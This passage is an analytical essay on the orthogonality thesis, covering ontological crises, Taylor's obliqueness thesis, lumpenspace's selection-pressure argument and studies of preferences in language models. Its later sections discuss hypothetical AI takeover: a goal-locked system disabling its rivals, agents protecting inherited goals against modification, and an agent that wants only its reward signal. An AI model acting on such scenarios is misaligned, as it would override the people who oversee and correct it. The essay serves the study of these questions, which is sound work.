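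Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* defends a default rule for making the choice. If something you value turns out to consist of parts, you should feel about the parts, suitably arranged, as you felt about the whole. Under this rule, someone who values warmth and learns that heat is molecular motion should keep valuing warmth and change only their idea of what it is. Coherence doesn't require this, because a person who stopped caring about warmth would be equally consistent. Arbital recommends keeping the value as the more sensible response to the confusion. Since this is advice about what to value and Taylor is predicting what agents will do, both could be right.

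Warmth is also a simple example. A person who valued the "heat" of fireplaces and chili peppers as one thing would have to decide whether both still counted. Bayesian Investor's 2018 blog post *Ontological Crises* points out that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is moderately obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes an agent that cannot translate at all. It has unlimited computing power and wants to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But its programmers let it consider only worlds made of indivisible atoms. When experiments reveal nuclear physics, the simplest explanation open to the agent is that a giant computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating the results. The agent then tries to make diamonds in the world outside the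 simulation. It has kept its goal intact, but its view of the world is badly mistaken.

The obvious remedy is to redefine carbon as any atom whose nucleus has six protons, but Arbital reports that nobody has proposed even a candidate formula for making such changes in general. Some details also depend on values. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, so the agent has to decide whether diamonds made from it count. People face a similar question about chimpanzees, which have some of the mental abilities that make people matter morally but lack others.

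Some goals avoid the problem. An agent that wants only a high reward signal can keep that goal through any change in its theory of physics, though de Blanc rejects this approach because the reward is only a stand-in for what designers want done in the world. The goal of calculating the digits of pi, one of Bostrom's examples, also doesn't depend on what matter is made of.

Even the concept of a paperclip could remain useful however much physics an agent knew, although Taylor thinks it is most relevant to agents of roughly human intelligence and becomes less natural above that level. No physical agent has the computing power to plan a factory particle by particle. A realistic agent would keep several levels of description at once, as Arbital notes, and would think about wings when designing an aircraft and atoms when doing chemistry.

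One commenter on Wei Dai's 2012 post denied that any translation is needed. The commenter argued that the world determines a person's mental map and the map determines the person's value judgments, so each state of the world already has a value. This approach keeps the old goal exactly, but it also keeps every mistake in the old way of perceiving. An agent that once judged paperclips by their appearance would have to keep valuing convincing fakes. Another commenter thought the problem couldn't be impossible because it has so many solutions, which fits Taylor's point that the agent has to choose.

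### Values that reuse mental machinery

Taylor links changing ontologies to the overlap between the code for a mind and the code for its goal. A formula for code length that allows for overlap is

length(agent) ≈ length(intelligence) + length(goal, given the intelligence).

The last term can be much smaller than the length of the goal on its own. It can never be larger by more than a constant, because a program can ignore the concepts it has and spell out the goal from scratch. Overlap therefore shortens the description of some goals without lengthening the others by more than that constant.

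The ontological argument adds that the discounts change as the agent learns. Humans have a single word for "paperclip", but a mind that thought only in terms of quantum fields would need a long definition. That mind might also need only one line to state some goal that people would struggle to express. The formula also leaves out running time, which can be long even for short code. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a later essay that builds on Taylor's, argues that a paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating between basic physics and a vague human idea of bent wire. The essay grants that it could do so, and the extra work would matter mainly if the agent had rivals that didn't have to do it.

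In the exchange about goals that people cannot achieve, Taylor conceded that Yudkowsky's exception for computational tractability might be too limited, since animals that cannot value mathematical beauty lack the concepts for it. Defenders of orthogonality make other exceptions. *General purpose intelligence* argues for the thesis but calls it false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence. For instance, an agent might want to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. But such goals are unusual, and few people who worry about paperclip maximizers would mind excluding them from the thesis.

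### Moral arguments that rely on symmetry

Taylor also argues that thinking leads people to notice symmetries among the things they care about and to adjust their values to fit. She lists, without endorsing, five unintuitive claims that she believes are more widely accepted among people who have thought hard about the issues. She finds it hard to see how such changes could be only updates of belief, with a fixed value function. But that description fits some of the cases well.

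One claim is that it would be better for one person to suffer terrible torture than for a vast number of people each to get a dust speck in the eye. The argument starts with the torture and replaces it with slightly milder pain for a thousand times as many people, which most people would call worse. This step is repeated until the pain is as slight as a dust speck. Someone who agrees at every step but still prefers the specks has circular preferences. Rejecting a step also has a drawback. A commenter on Wei Dai's 2012 post cited a proof that anyone who gives torture absolute priority might as well ignore dust specks entirely, since in practice the options will always differ at least slightly in the chance of torture.

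Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion has a similar structure. The conclusion is that for any population of very happy people, a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Many people find the premises plausible and the conclusion unacceptable, so they must give something up to be consistent. In both cases, the person learns that their judgments conflict, but no fact about pain or happiness determines which one to drop, and two careful people could choose differently. It is natural to describe this as a change in values, and these cases fit Taylor's thesis best.

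Another claim is that people are far too cautious about betting. Suppose someone with $100,000 turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Even if each extra dollar matters less as people get richer, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility, this person should accept. Someone who wants money for what it can buy, and who starts taking such bets after seeing the calculation, has corrected a mistake about means while keeping the same final goal.

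The other two claims concern personal identity and consciousness. People who think they survive only if their atoms do may hear that physics doesn't distinguish between identical arrangements of atoms, and come to accept a perfect copy as themselves. This changes only their beliefs if they always wanted to survive and were wrong about what survival requires, but it changes their values if they cared about those particular atoms. Most people have never had reason to separate wanting to survive from wanting to keep their atoms, so there may be no fact about which they wanted. This supports Taylor's view that beliefs and values are mixed together. Beliefs and values are easier to separate in someone who becomes convinced that a computer copy of a brain would be conscious, because that person can care about conscious beings throughout and revise only the belief about which beings are conscious.

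Taylor gives no survey evidence for the pattern. Even if it exists, thought alone may not have produced the views. People who enjoy such arguments may have been more willing to accept odd conclusions from the start, and they also persuade one another.

### The human brain

Human values, at least, would fit strong orthogonality if the brain had one part for beliefs and another for values, and the values part stayed constant. Taylor doubts that brains work this way. Brain regions connect in ways that nobody fully understands, and even a part that seems to hold values may work like deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. These estimates look like values, but they also contain what the network has learned about the world.

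However, Q-learning has a separate source of reward, which can stay fixed while the estimates change. The brain may have something similar in its responses to hunger, pain and company. Taylor replies that any part untouched by language and reflection can deal only with the kinds of things our ancestors encountered, so it is unlikely to apply to the universe that physics describes. People come to have values about anything larger partly through language and reflection. If this is right, the fixed part exists but is too narrow to be what most people mean by human values.

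Taylor's example of how reflection alters values is the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues that people should give much more to the distant poor. In his best-known argument, Singer starts from most readers' belief that they ought to wade into a pond to save a drowning child, and argues that distance makes no moral difference. Readers who then give money can reasonably say they have learned what their values required. But they also made a choice, because they could have restored consistency by deciding that the child in the pond had a weaker claim than they thought. It is often hard to tell from behaviour whether reflection has changed someone's values. Taylor notes that people sometimes switch between calling selfishness and calling altruism their ultimate goal while acting much as before, since both goals require money and health.

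William Gillis (2016), in *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, had drawn a bolder conclusion from the messiness of the brain. He argued that people have no single utility function. Different circuits are active over morning coffee and on an evening walk, and each responds to a disturbing discovery in its own way before the results merge. This helps people survive changes of worldview, but it also lets their values drift. If this is the only way to survive such changes, any AI capable of pioneering science would also be open to value drift, and a rigid paperclip maximizer could not do the science it needed to become dangerous.

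Gillis's only example is humans, who may cope in another way. According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, people mostly keep their old picture of a world made up of themselves, other people and inert matter, and consult physics only when it helps with a prediction. They never have to decide which movements of particles amount to pain. Wei Dai doubted that this would keep working in a future with many copies of the same person or merged minds. But the human case suggests that a mind can learn a good deal of science without translating its values. Taylor accepts that the argument about brains doesn't rule out orthogonality for a superintelligence. The argument does raise the question of whether humans have values definite enough for a superintelligence to share.

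### How oblique, and what follows in practice

Taylor compares trying to influence the far future to steering a boat in a current. Sailors can't get where they want by ignoring the current or by simply drifting. If it is strong, they have to go largely with it and plan their course around it. By this analogy, people who want a large influence on the far future would have to accept some of the changes in values that come with greater intelligence.

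Taylor roughly guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", meaning almost diagonal, though she admits it is unclear what question this answers. A commenter suspected the angle was more like 60 degrees, and thought nobody can yet work out how often different ways of building agents would lead to each possible final utility function, which is roughly what one would need to give the angle a meaning. Taylor's arguments also don't favour a small angle, because if agents have to choose how to translate their goals and which conflicting judgments to drop, they have many opportunities to end up far apart.

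Wei Dai asked what difference the thesis makes. He thought AI alignment was as important as ever, as long as superintelligences don't all end up with the same values and only some of those values could count as ours. He thought Taylor's view was in practice much closer to Yudkowsky's than to Land's. Yudkowsky had recognized similar complications early on, with ideas such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.

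Taylor disagreed, arguing that people have less influence than orthogonality suggests and can influence only a translation of their values, which differs from the original. She questioned two assumptions behind CEV, that values are easy to extrapolate through changes of ontology and that "our CEV" refers to a definite thing. Even with a formal definition, she argued, an AI would be uncertain about what the definition implied, and logical induction shows that there is more than one way to resolve such uncertainty.

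The two sides are closer on this point than they seem. Arbital grants that humans don't start with coherent preferences, and presents extrapolated volition as an attempt to derive reasonably coherent ones. The remaining question is whether the result would be close enough to what people now care about to count as theirs. Wei Dai asked whether Taylor meant that nobody could build or become a superintelligence that shared our present values, so that we would have to choose between alignment and superintelligence. Taylor said this was close, and that she thought aligning a superintelligence with existing human values was impossible. Her arguments don't support a claim that strong, because they show that some values shift but not how far.

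Taylor also draws political conclusions. She does not call alignment with human values a priority or ask for a global shutdown of AI development to make time for it. She also opposes more AI regulation on the margin, though she says she has no full argument for that view. She would rather people focused on modest increases in intelligence, such as what a person can do with the help of neural networks, and tried to limit how much their values drift at each step. Taylor says this is a bit like CEV, except in reality instead of in a thought experiment.

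Wei Dai was unsure about too many philosophical questions to accept this. He wanted a legitimate and trustworthy group, not including himself, to "grab hold of the whole future", or else a pause in AI development, to keep people's options open in case control of the future turned out to matter. He argued that anyone dismissing the idea would have to be confident that several philosophical positions were false, and he didn't know how anyone could be.

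Taylor answered that attempts to control the future have a mostly bad record. She noted that a communist who expected capitalism to destroy human values could have called world communism the cautious choice. She also saw a risk of "Pascal's mugging", in which a small chance of an enormous gain outweighs every ordinary consideration. Another participant thought people had done well when they tried to keep humanity in control without putting themselves in charge, and gave industrialization as an example. Taylor replied that industrialists had sought control over only part of the future, on a human timescale.

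The historical examples are stronger evidence against seizing control than against a pause, which Wei Dai had offered as an alternative. Taylor also defended her approach as ordinary science. Others could refute her claim by finding a workable way to separate beliefs from values, and she would assume it was true until someone did. That is a reasonable way to choose a research topic, but Wei Dai was worried about decisions that nobody could reverse if the assumption proved false.

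## The later dispute over whether intelligence pushes values in one direction

Taylor's guess that intelligence and values are only 3 degrees apart implied that values nearly converge, but her arguments in *The Obliqueness Thesis* gave little reason to expect this. She later looked for one by asking whether some goals make the agents that hold them more intelligent.

### Goals that make an agent smarter

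To assess whether intelligence pushes values in one direction, Taylor needed a measure of intelligence that doesn't favour one particular goal. Counting staples, for example, would underrate a capable paperclip maximizer. In *Measuring intelligence and reverse-engineering goals*, Taylor proposes that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it tends to achieve convergent instrumental goals, such as gathering energy, which help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer could both learn to harvest the energy of stars, and both would score well. Because the measure depends on what an agent tends to achieve, a good planner that has bad luck still counts as intelligent.

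Taylor starts with an architecture, meaning a family of programs with the same basic design, and picks out the programs that are equally intelligent. She then asks whether something like a final goal explains the remaining differences in their behavior. Decision theorists usually start instead with a utility function and ask how an agent would pursue it.

A small example shows why the goal may be hard to find. An agent begins in a state called "start" and can move left or right, after which it stays where it is forever. It assigns a value to each state, and the value of a state must equal the value of the best state it can move to next:

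V(start) = max(V(left), V(right)).

The values of left and right can be any numbers, so together they act as the agent's final goal, and they determine the value of start. If left is worth 5 and right is worth 3, start must be worth 5. Someone who wants the agent to prefer the right side can cut the value of left to 1, but then has to lower start to 3. In an agent with thousands of connected states, a careless change to one value could make the agent misjudge its options and waste effort. Yudkowsky had argued that for any physical system that responds to an argument in one way, there could be another that responds in the opposite way, but Taylor argues that the altered system may be less intelligent.

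Some goals clearly reduce intelligence by this measure. An agent that wants immediate results won't take time to gather energy, and an agent that wants to die as soon as possible will gather none. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would accept such exceptions. Taylor is more interested in goals that make an agent unusually intelligent. She imagines a class of agents that all believe in Newton's physics and want to arrange matter in various ways. A few of them happen to want arrangements that are, unknown to them, working quantum computers, so they end up with far more computing power than the others. Taylor admits that this case is strange, because the agents never correct their physics. But she thinks that agents that simply like varied and interesting arrangements would also be more likely to stumble on quantum computing. Her rough guess is that the goals that make agents especially intelligent tend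 to include wanting more intelligence in the universe, a view close to Land's.

This conclusion depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Suppose two agents plan equally well, but one wants energy for its own sake and the other wants it for making paperclips. The second will eventually spend its energy, so it may score lower even though it plans just as well. A measure built out of instrumental goals will favour agents that treat those goals as ends. One commenter objected that the usefulness of such goals should be proved for games with many turns, whereas a definition of intelligence should cover any game. Taylor replied that she wanted a measure that would recognize a capable AI with the wrong goals as intelligent, and that the important cases, such as inventing technology, take many turns. That is a good reason to use the measure when thinking about AI risk, but a weak basis for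 concluding that intelligent agents tend to value intelligence for its own sake.

Taylor gave a more practical example in a later comment on LessWrong, about training a program to beat the video game Minecraft by reinforcement learning. Rewarding the program only when it wins fails in practice, because a beginner almost never wins by luck and so gets no feedback. If winning took ten steps, and a beginner had a one-in-ten chance of finding each, it would win about once in ten billion attempts. Designers therefore also reward the program for actions such as exploring and collecting resources. The resulting agent's goals aren't exactly those of its designers, but it is much more likely to win.

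Taylor infers that reinforcement learning is not an orthogonal architecture, because some reward functions produce more capable agents than others. She thinks a similar problem arose in evolution, which may be why animals don't simply want to spread their genes, and why some carry out fixed routines as if the routines were ends in themselves. Taylor suspects that orthogonality holds for "almost no architectures", although she grants that it may hold for at least one.

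This is consistent with most of Yudkowsky's thesis, because he claimed only that a suitable design exists for each goal. He had also argued that an agent doesn't need to value curiosity for its own sake. If curiosity would lead to more paperclips, a competent paperclip maximizer would realize this and investigate whatever a curious agent would. A beginner at Minecraft can't do this because it doesn't yet know what leads to victory, but an agent that already understood the game could plan for victory directly. The example is good evidence that goals affect how capable an agent becomes in training, but much weaker evidence about what a highly capable agent can want.

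### The argument from selection

On 30 April 2026, the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace published *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. The two had discussed these questions for years, and Taylor says lumpenspace got her to read Land. The essay accepts Taylor's view that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly, but treats it as the weaker version of the case against orthogonality. It defends a stronger version, in which values also change in a particular direction, towards wanting more intelligence.

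The essay distinguishes two kinds of orthogonality. Logical orthogonality is the same as the weak form of the thesis, and lumpenspace accepts it. Empirical orthogonality is the claim that realistic training, selection, self-modification and competition could leave a highly intelligent system with an arbitrary goal, and lumpenspace rejects it. The essay doesn't predict that the winning systems will be kind to people, since an AI could understand human morality perfectly and not care about it.

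Lumpenspace argues that keeping a simple goal takes extra work. Besides translating "paperclip" into each new ontology, the agent must go on treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that it wants them only because of an accident in training. It must also refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable, and hold off rivals that pursue general capability directly. Lumpenspace concedes that a paperclip maximizer could do science and collect computing power as means to its end. But over a long competition, agents that value intelligence for its own sake would have an advantage because they don't have to do this work.

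How much this matters depends on how the burden of keeping a goal grows, which lumpenspace doesn't work out. Suppose two agents start at the same size, and keeping its goal makes one agent's growth factor 1 percent smaller than the other's in each period. After 500 periods it will be less than 1 percent of its rival's size, because 0.99^500 is about 0.007. But if the burden is fixed, like storing a definition of a paperclip and checking it now and then, it becomes negligible as the agent grows. A patient paperclip maximizer would rarely need to think about paperclips. Taylor herself describes one that keeps improving its intelligence until late in the history of the universe and only then starts making paperclips.

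Humans are lumpenspace's main example of intelligence transforming goals. An urge to explore the next valley grew into mapping the faint radiation from the early universe, and a desire for status led to rockets and abstract mathematics. These cases fit Taylor's claim that thinking changes values, but they don't show that the change leads towards intelligence. Lumpenspace's own examples of what people care about include monasteries, fictional characters and chess.

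One commenter also pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as there are endless kinds of mathematics to explore. Two agents could both want to become as intelligent as possible and still do very different things with the universe. Diagonality requires final goals to converge to a point, and they might not do so even if selection favours a love of intelligence.

### Whether one system could lock in its goal

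According to lumpenspace, the strongest objection is that a system with a simple goal might need to win only once. If it gained a decisive lead and disabled its rivals, nothing would be left to select against its goal. In the essay, lumpenspace answers that the system would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it couldn't fully predict, so it would need to become more intelligent. In the comments, lumpenspace compared such a system to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then broke up.

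Those empires are poor models for a machine that could copy its goal exactly into every successor. A ruler that needs intelligence also doesn't have to value it for its own sake, because it can keep getting smarter in order to protect its paperclips. A reader of an early draft had told lumpenspace that the whole question depends on whether a ruler with a stable goal is possible. This reader thought that some goals could never be locked in because they contain hidden contradictions, but that engineers might lock in a narrow goal precise enough to write as a program and burn into a chip. If that is right, simple goals are the easiest to preserve, which is nearly the reverse of lumpenspace's conclusion.

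The essay also argues that it is contradictory for an AI to be reflective enough to take over the world and yet never notice that its goal is an accident of training. Another commenter predicted that Yudkowsky would say the AI would notice and not care. People know that evolution gave them their values, and most keep those values anyway. This reply seems right, but it does not address the argument from competition, since an agent can lose to its rivals whatever it thinks about where its goal came from.

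To their credit, lumpenspace lists evidence that would count against the view:

- more capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on through major changes of ontology;
- self-modifying systems protect whatever goals they inherited;
- agents that optimize for intelligence regularly lose to rigid, narrow ones in complex environments;
- reflection does not unsettle narrow goals in people or machines;
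- a single system locks in a simple goal before competition can affect it.

A contest between intelligence-seeking agents and narrow ones would be the most useful of these tests, because it could help show which direction values change in. Testing whether an agent's goals match the ones its designers trained is less useful, because goals that drifted at random wouldn't match either.

### What the thesis claimed, and what thinking costs

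Several readers thought lumpenspace was attacking a claim that isn't part of the orthogonality thesis. One argued that even the strong form is about what a designer with a deep understanding of intelligence could build from scratch in a universe with no competitors. Competition does make some goals more likely than others. This reader wasn't sure the strong form was true, either, and offered the difficult case of an agent that fills the universe with paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. The goal is easy to state, but the false belief might cause trouble throughout the agent's mathematics.

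Taylor defended her choice of target by saying that when someone suggests an AI would come to want something complex and interesting, people often reply by citing the orthogonality thesis, as if it showed that the AI would want something like paperclips. The weak form doesn't support that inference. In the same discussion, lumpenspace quoted an informal poll in which 14 of 16 respondents said the thesis implies that intelligence and goals have no relationship or only an extremely weak one. The poll is too small to show how common this reading is, but some people clearly hold it.

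Benson-Tilsen advised consistently calling the disputed claim "empirical orthogonality", because the essay instead uses "strong orthogonality" in its title and parts of its text. The distinction matters because a goal that usually loses in competition might still be easy to design into an agent, so lumpenspace's argument could succeed completely without refuting strong orthogonality.

Another objection is that competition does shape goals but doesn't favour intelligence. Thinking and detailed models of the world both use energy, so selection tends to remove any intelligence that uses more energy than it brings in. New kinds of intelligence have sometimes opened up new sources of energy, but this can't go on forever if the laws of physics limit what there is to find. In a universe with a fixed supply of energy, the winners might be "locusts", simple self-replicating probes with just enough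 intelligence to spread and consume everything. The commenter who raised this objection thought that Land's followers would then have to abandon their view or call the locusts a good outcome.

Taylor answered that these costs produce an ecosystem with many levels of intelligence. Humans use more energy than ants but can do things that ants can't. She argued that in a war between civilizations, more probes wouldn't help a side with a bad strategy, so the winning groups would combine several kinds of mind, including very intelligent ones. Another commenter added that the most thoughtful species on Earth controls most of the available energy. For lumpenspace, intelligence means being able to think harder when it helps, not thinking hard all the time.

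Taylor's answer is a good reply to the claim that simple replicators must win. But it doesn't show that the winners would value intelligence for itself, because an alliance can employ brilliant strategists to pursue almost any goal. The distinction between ability and habit only partly supports lumpenspace's argument, since maintaining the ability to think hard also takes resources. A large brain uses energy even when its owner has no difficult problem to solve.

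### Taylor and Benson-Tilsen on what is worth keeping

Taylor and Benson-Tilsen, who had agreed on the name "obliqueness" in 2024, discussed the essay at length. At Taylor's suggestion, Benson-Tilsen read three of Land's pieces. In one of them, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues that thinking happens only when something drives it, so a powerful mind must want to think and can't be the slave of an unrelated purpose. As evidence, he points out that large, independent brains took a very long time to evolve, which suggests to him that evolution had trouble controlling them.

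Benson-Tilsen agreed that intelligence and wanting are probably "heavily overlapping / entangled". Many goals require a mind to keep growing. For instance, two people who want to stay friends forever may want to continue developing in ways that keep them interesting to each other. But he saw no reason why wanting to think should exclude every other final goal. He also had simpler explanations for why large brains evolved late. Brains use a lot of energy, and an animal that can't learn from others has to invent everything for itself, so extra brainpower soon stops being worth it. Taylor guessed that Benson-Tilsen was more correct than Land about the biology.

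Taylor defended a more moderate version of Land's claim. If one part of a mind scored possible futures by a simple rule, smarter parts might get around it, much as daemons would. Taylor noted that a MIRI theorist could accept much of this. Early AIs might well lose their original goals, become more intelligent and only later settle on a goal they could keep. Such a theorist and Land would still disagree about whether that later goal could be anything other than intelligence.

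They also disagreed about what is good. Taylor said that "intelligence is good" fits her view better than "human intelligence is good", and that she cares more about humans than other animals largely because humans think better. If dogs were as smart as people, she might value them as much. But she thinks Land goes too far in calling intelligence indistinguishable from the will to think. She allows that a paperclip maximizer could postpone making paperclips, though she notes that people disagree about how plausible this is. She also separates what is good from what she wants, and both from what every kind of mind could accept. For example, she wouldn't want an AI that tortured people to become more intelligent.

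Benson-Tilsen thinks much of what matters to people depends on how humans happened to evolve, and that other intelligent beings might never come to share it. He expects that after long and healthy reflection, people would want a future with almost no torture or killing of sentient beings, and with many freely growing minds that seek each other out for love, play and conversation. He favours making humans more intelligent, but is fairly sure that if AI systems rapidly improved themselves from where things now stand, the result would be something he strongly doesn't want.

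Taylor doubted that anyone could predict so confidently what people with far greater intelligence would value. She guessed that they would probably not agree to a ban on killing sentient beings, though they might well want freely growing minds. Her doubt is reasonable, but it does not reassure someone who wants to protect these things. If nobody knows whether reflection would preserve a value, leaving the outcome to competition, which is not directed at that value, risks losing it.

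### Preferences in language models

Yudkowsky still expects intelligence to bring agreement about facts but not about goals. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to his book with Nate Soares, argues that minds that predict well will make similar predictions, because there is only one reality to check them against, but that minds that are good at steering towards outcomes will often steer towards different ones.

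Larger language models have more similar preferences, but this doesn't show that intelligence itself makes values converge. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose repeatedly between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and fitted a utility function to each model's choices. Larger models were more consistent, and the largest had circular preferences in fewer than 1 percent of the sampled triples. The models' utilities also became more alike as the models grew, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is because the models learned from much of the same text. The models didn't clearly move toward the values Land predicts, either. Their liking for non-coercive power didn't rise with scale, and larger models were generally more opposed to coercive power.

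Later experiments cast doubt on whether these preferences are goals. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put similar choices to five models as part of ordinary tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another, such as lives in different regions, changed by a median factor of 2.47. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent preferences in seven models, then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its essay, translation or other piece of work was the best. Judges preferred the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better piece 76.8 percent of the time.
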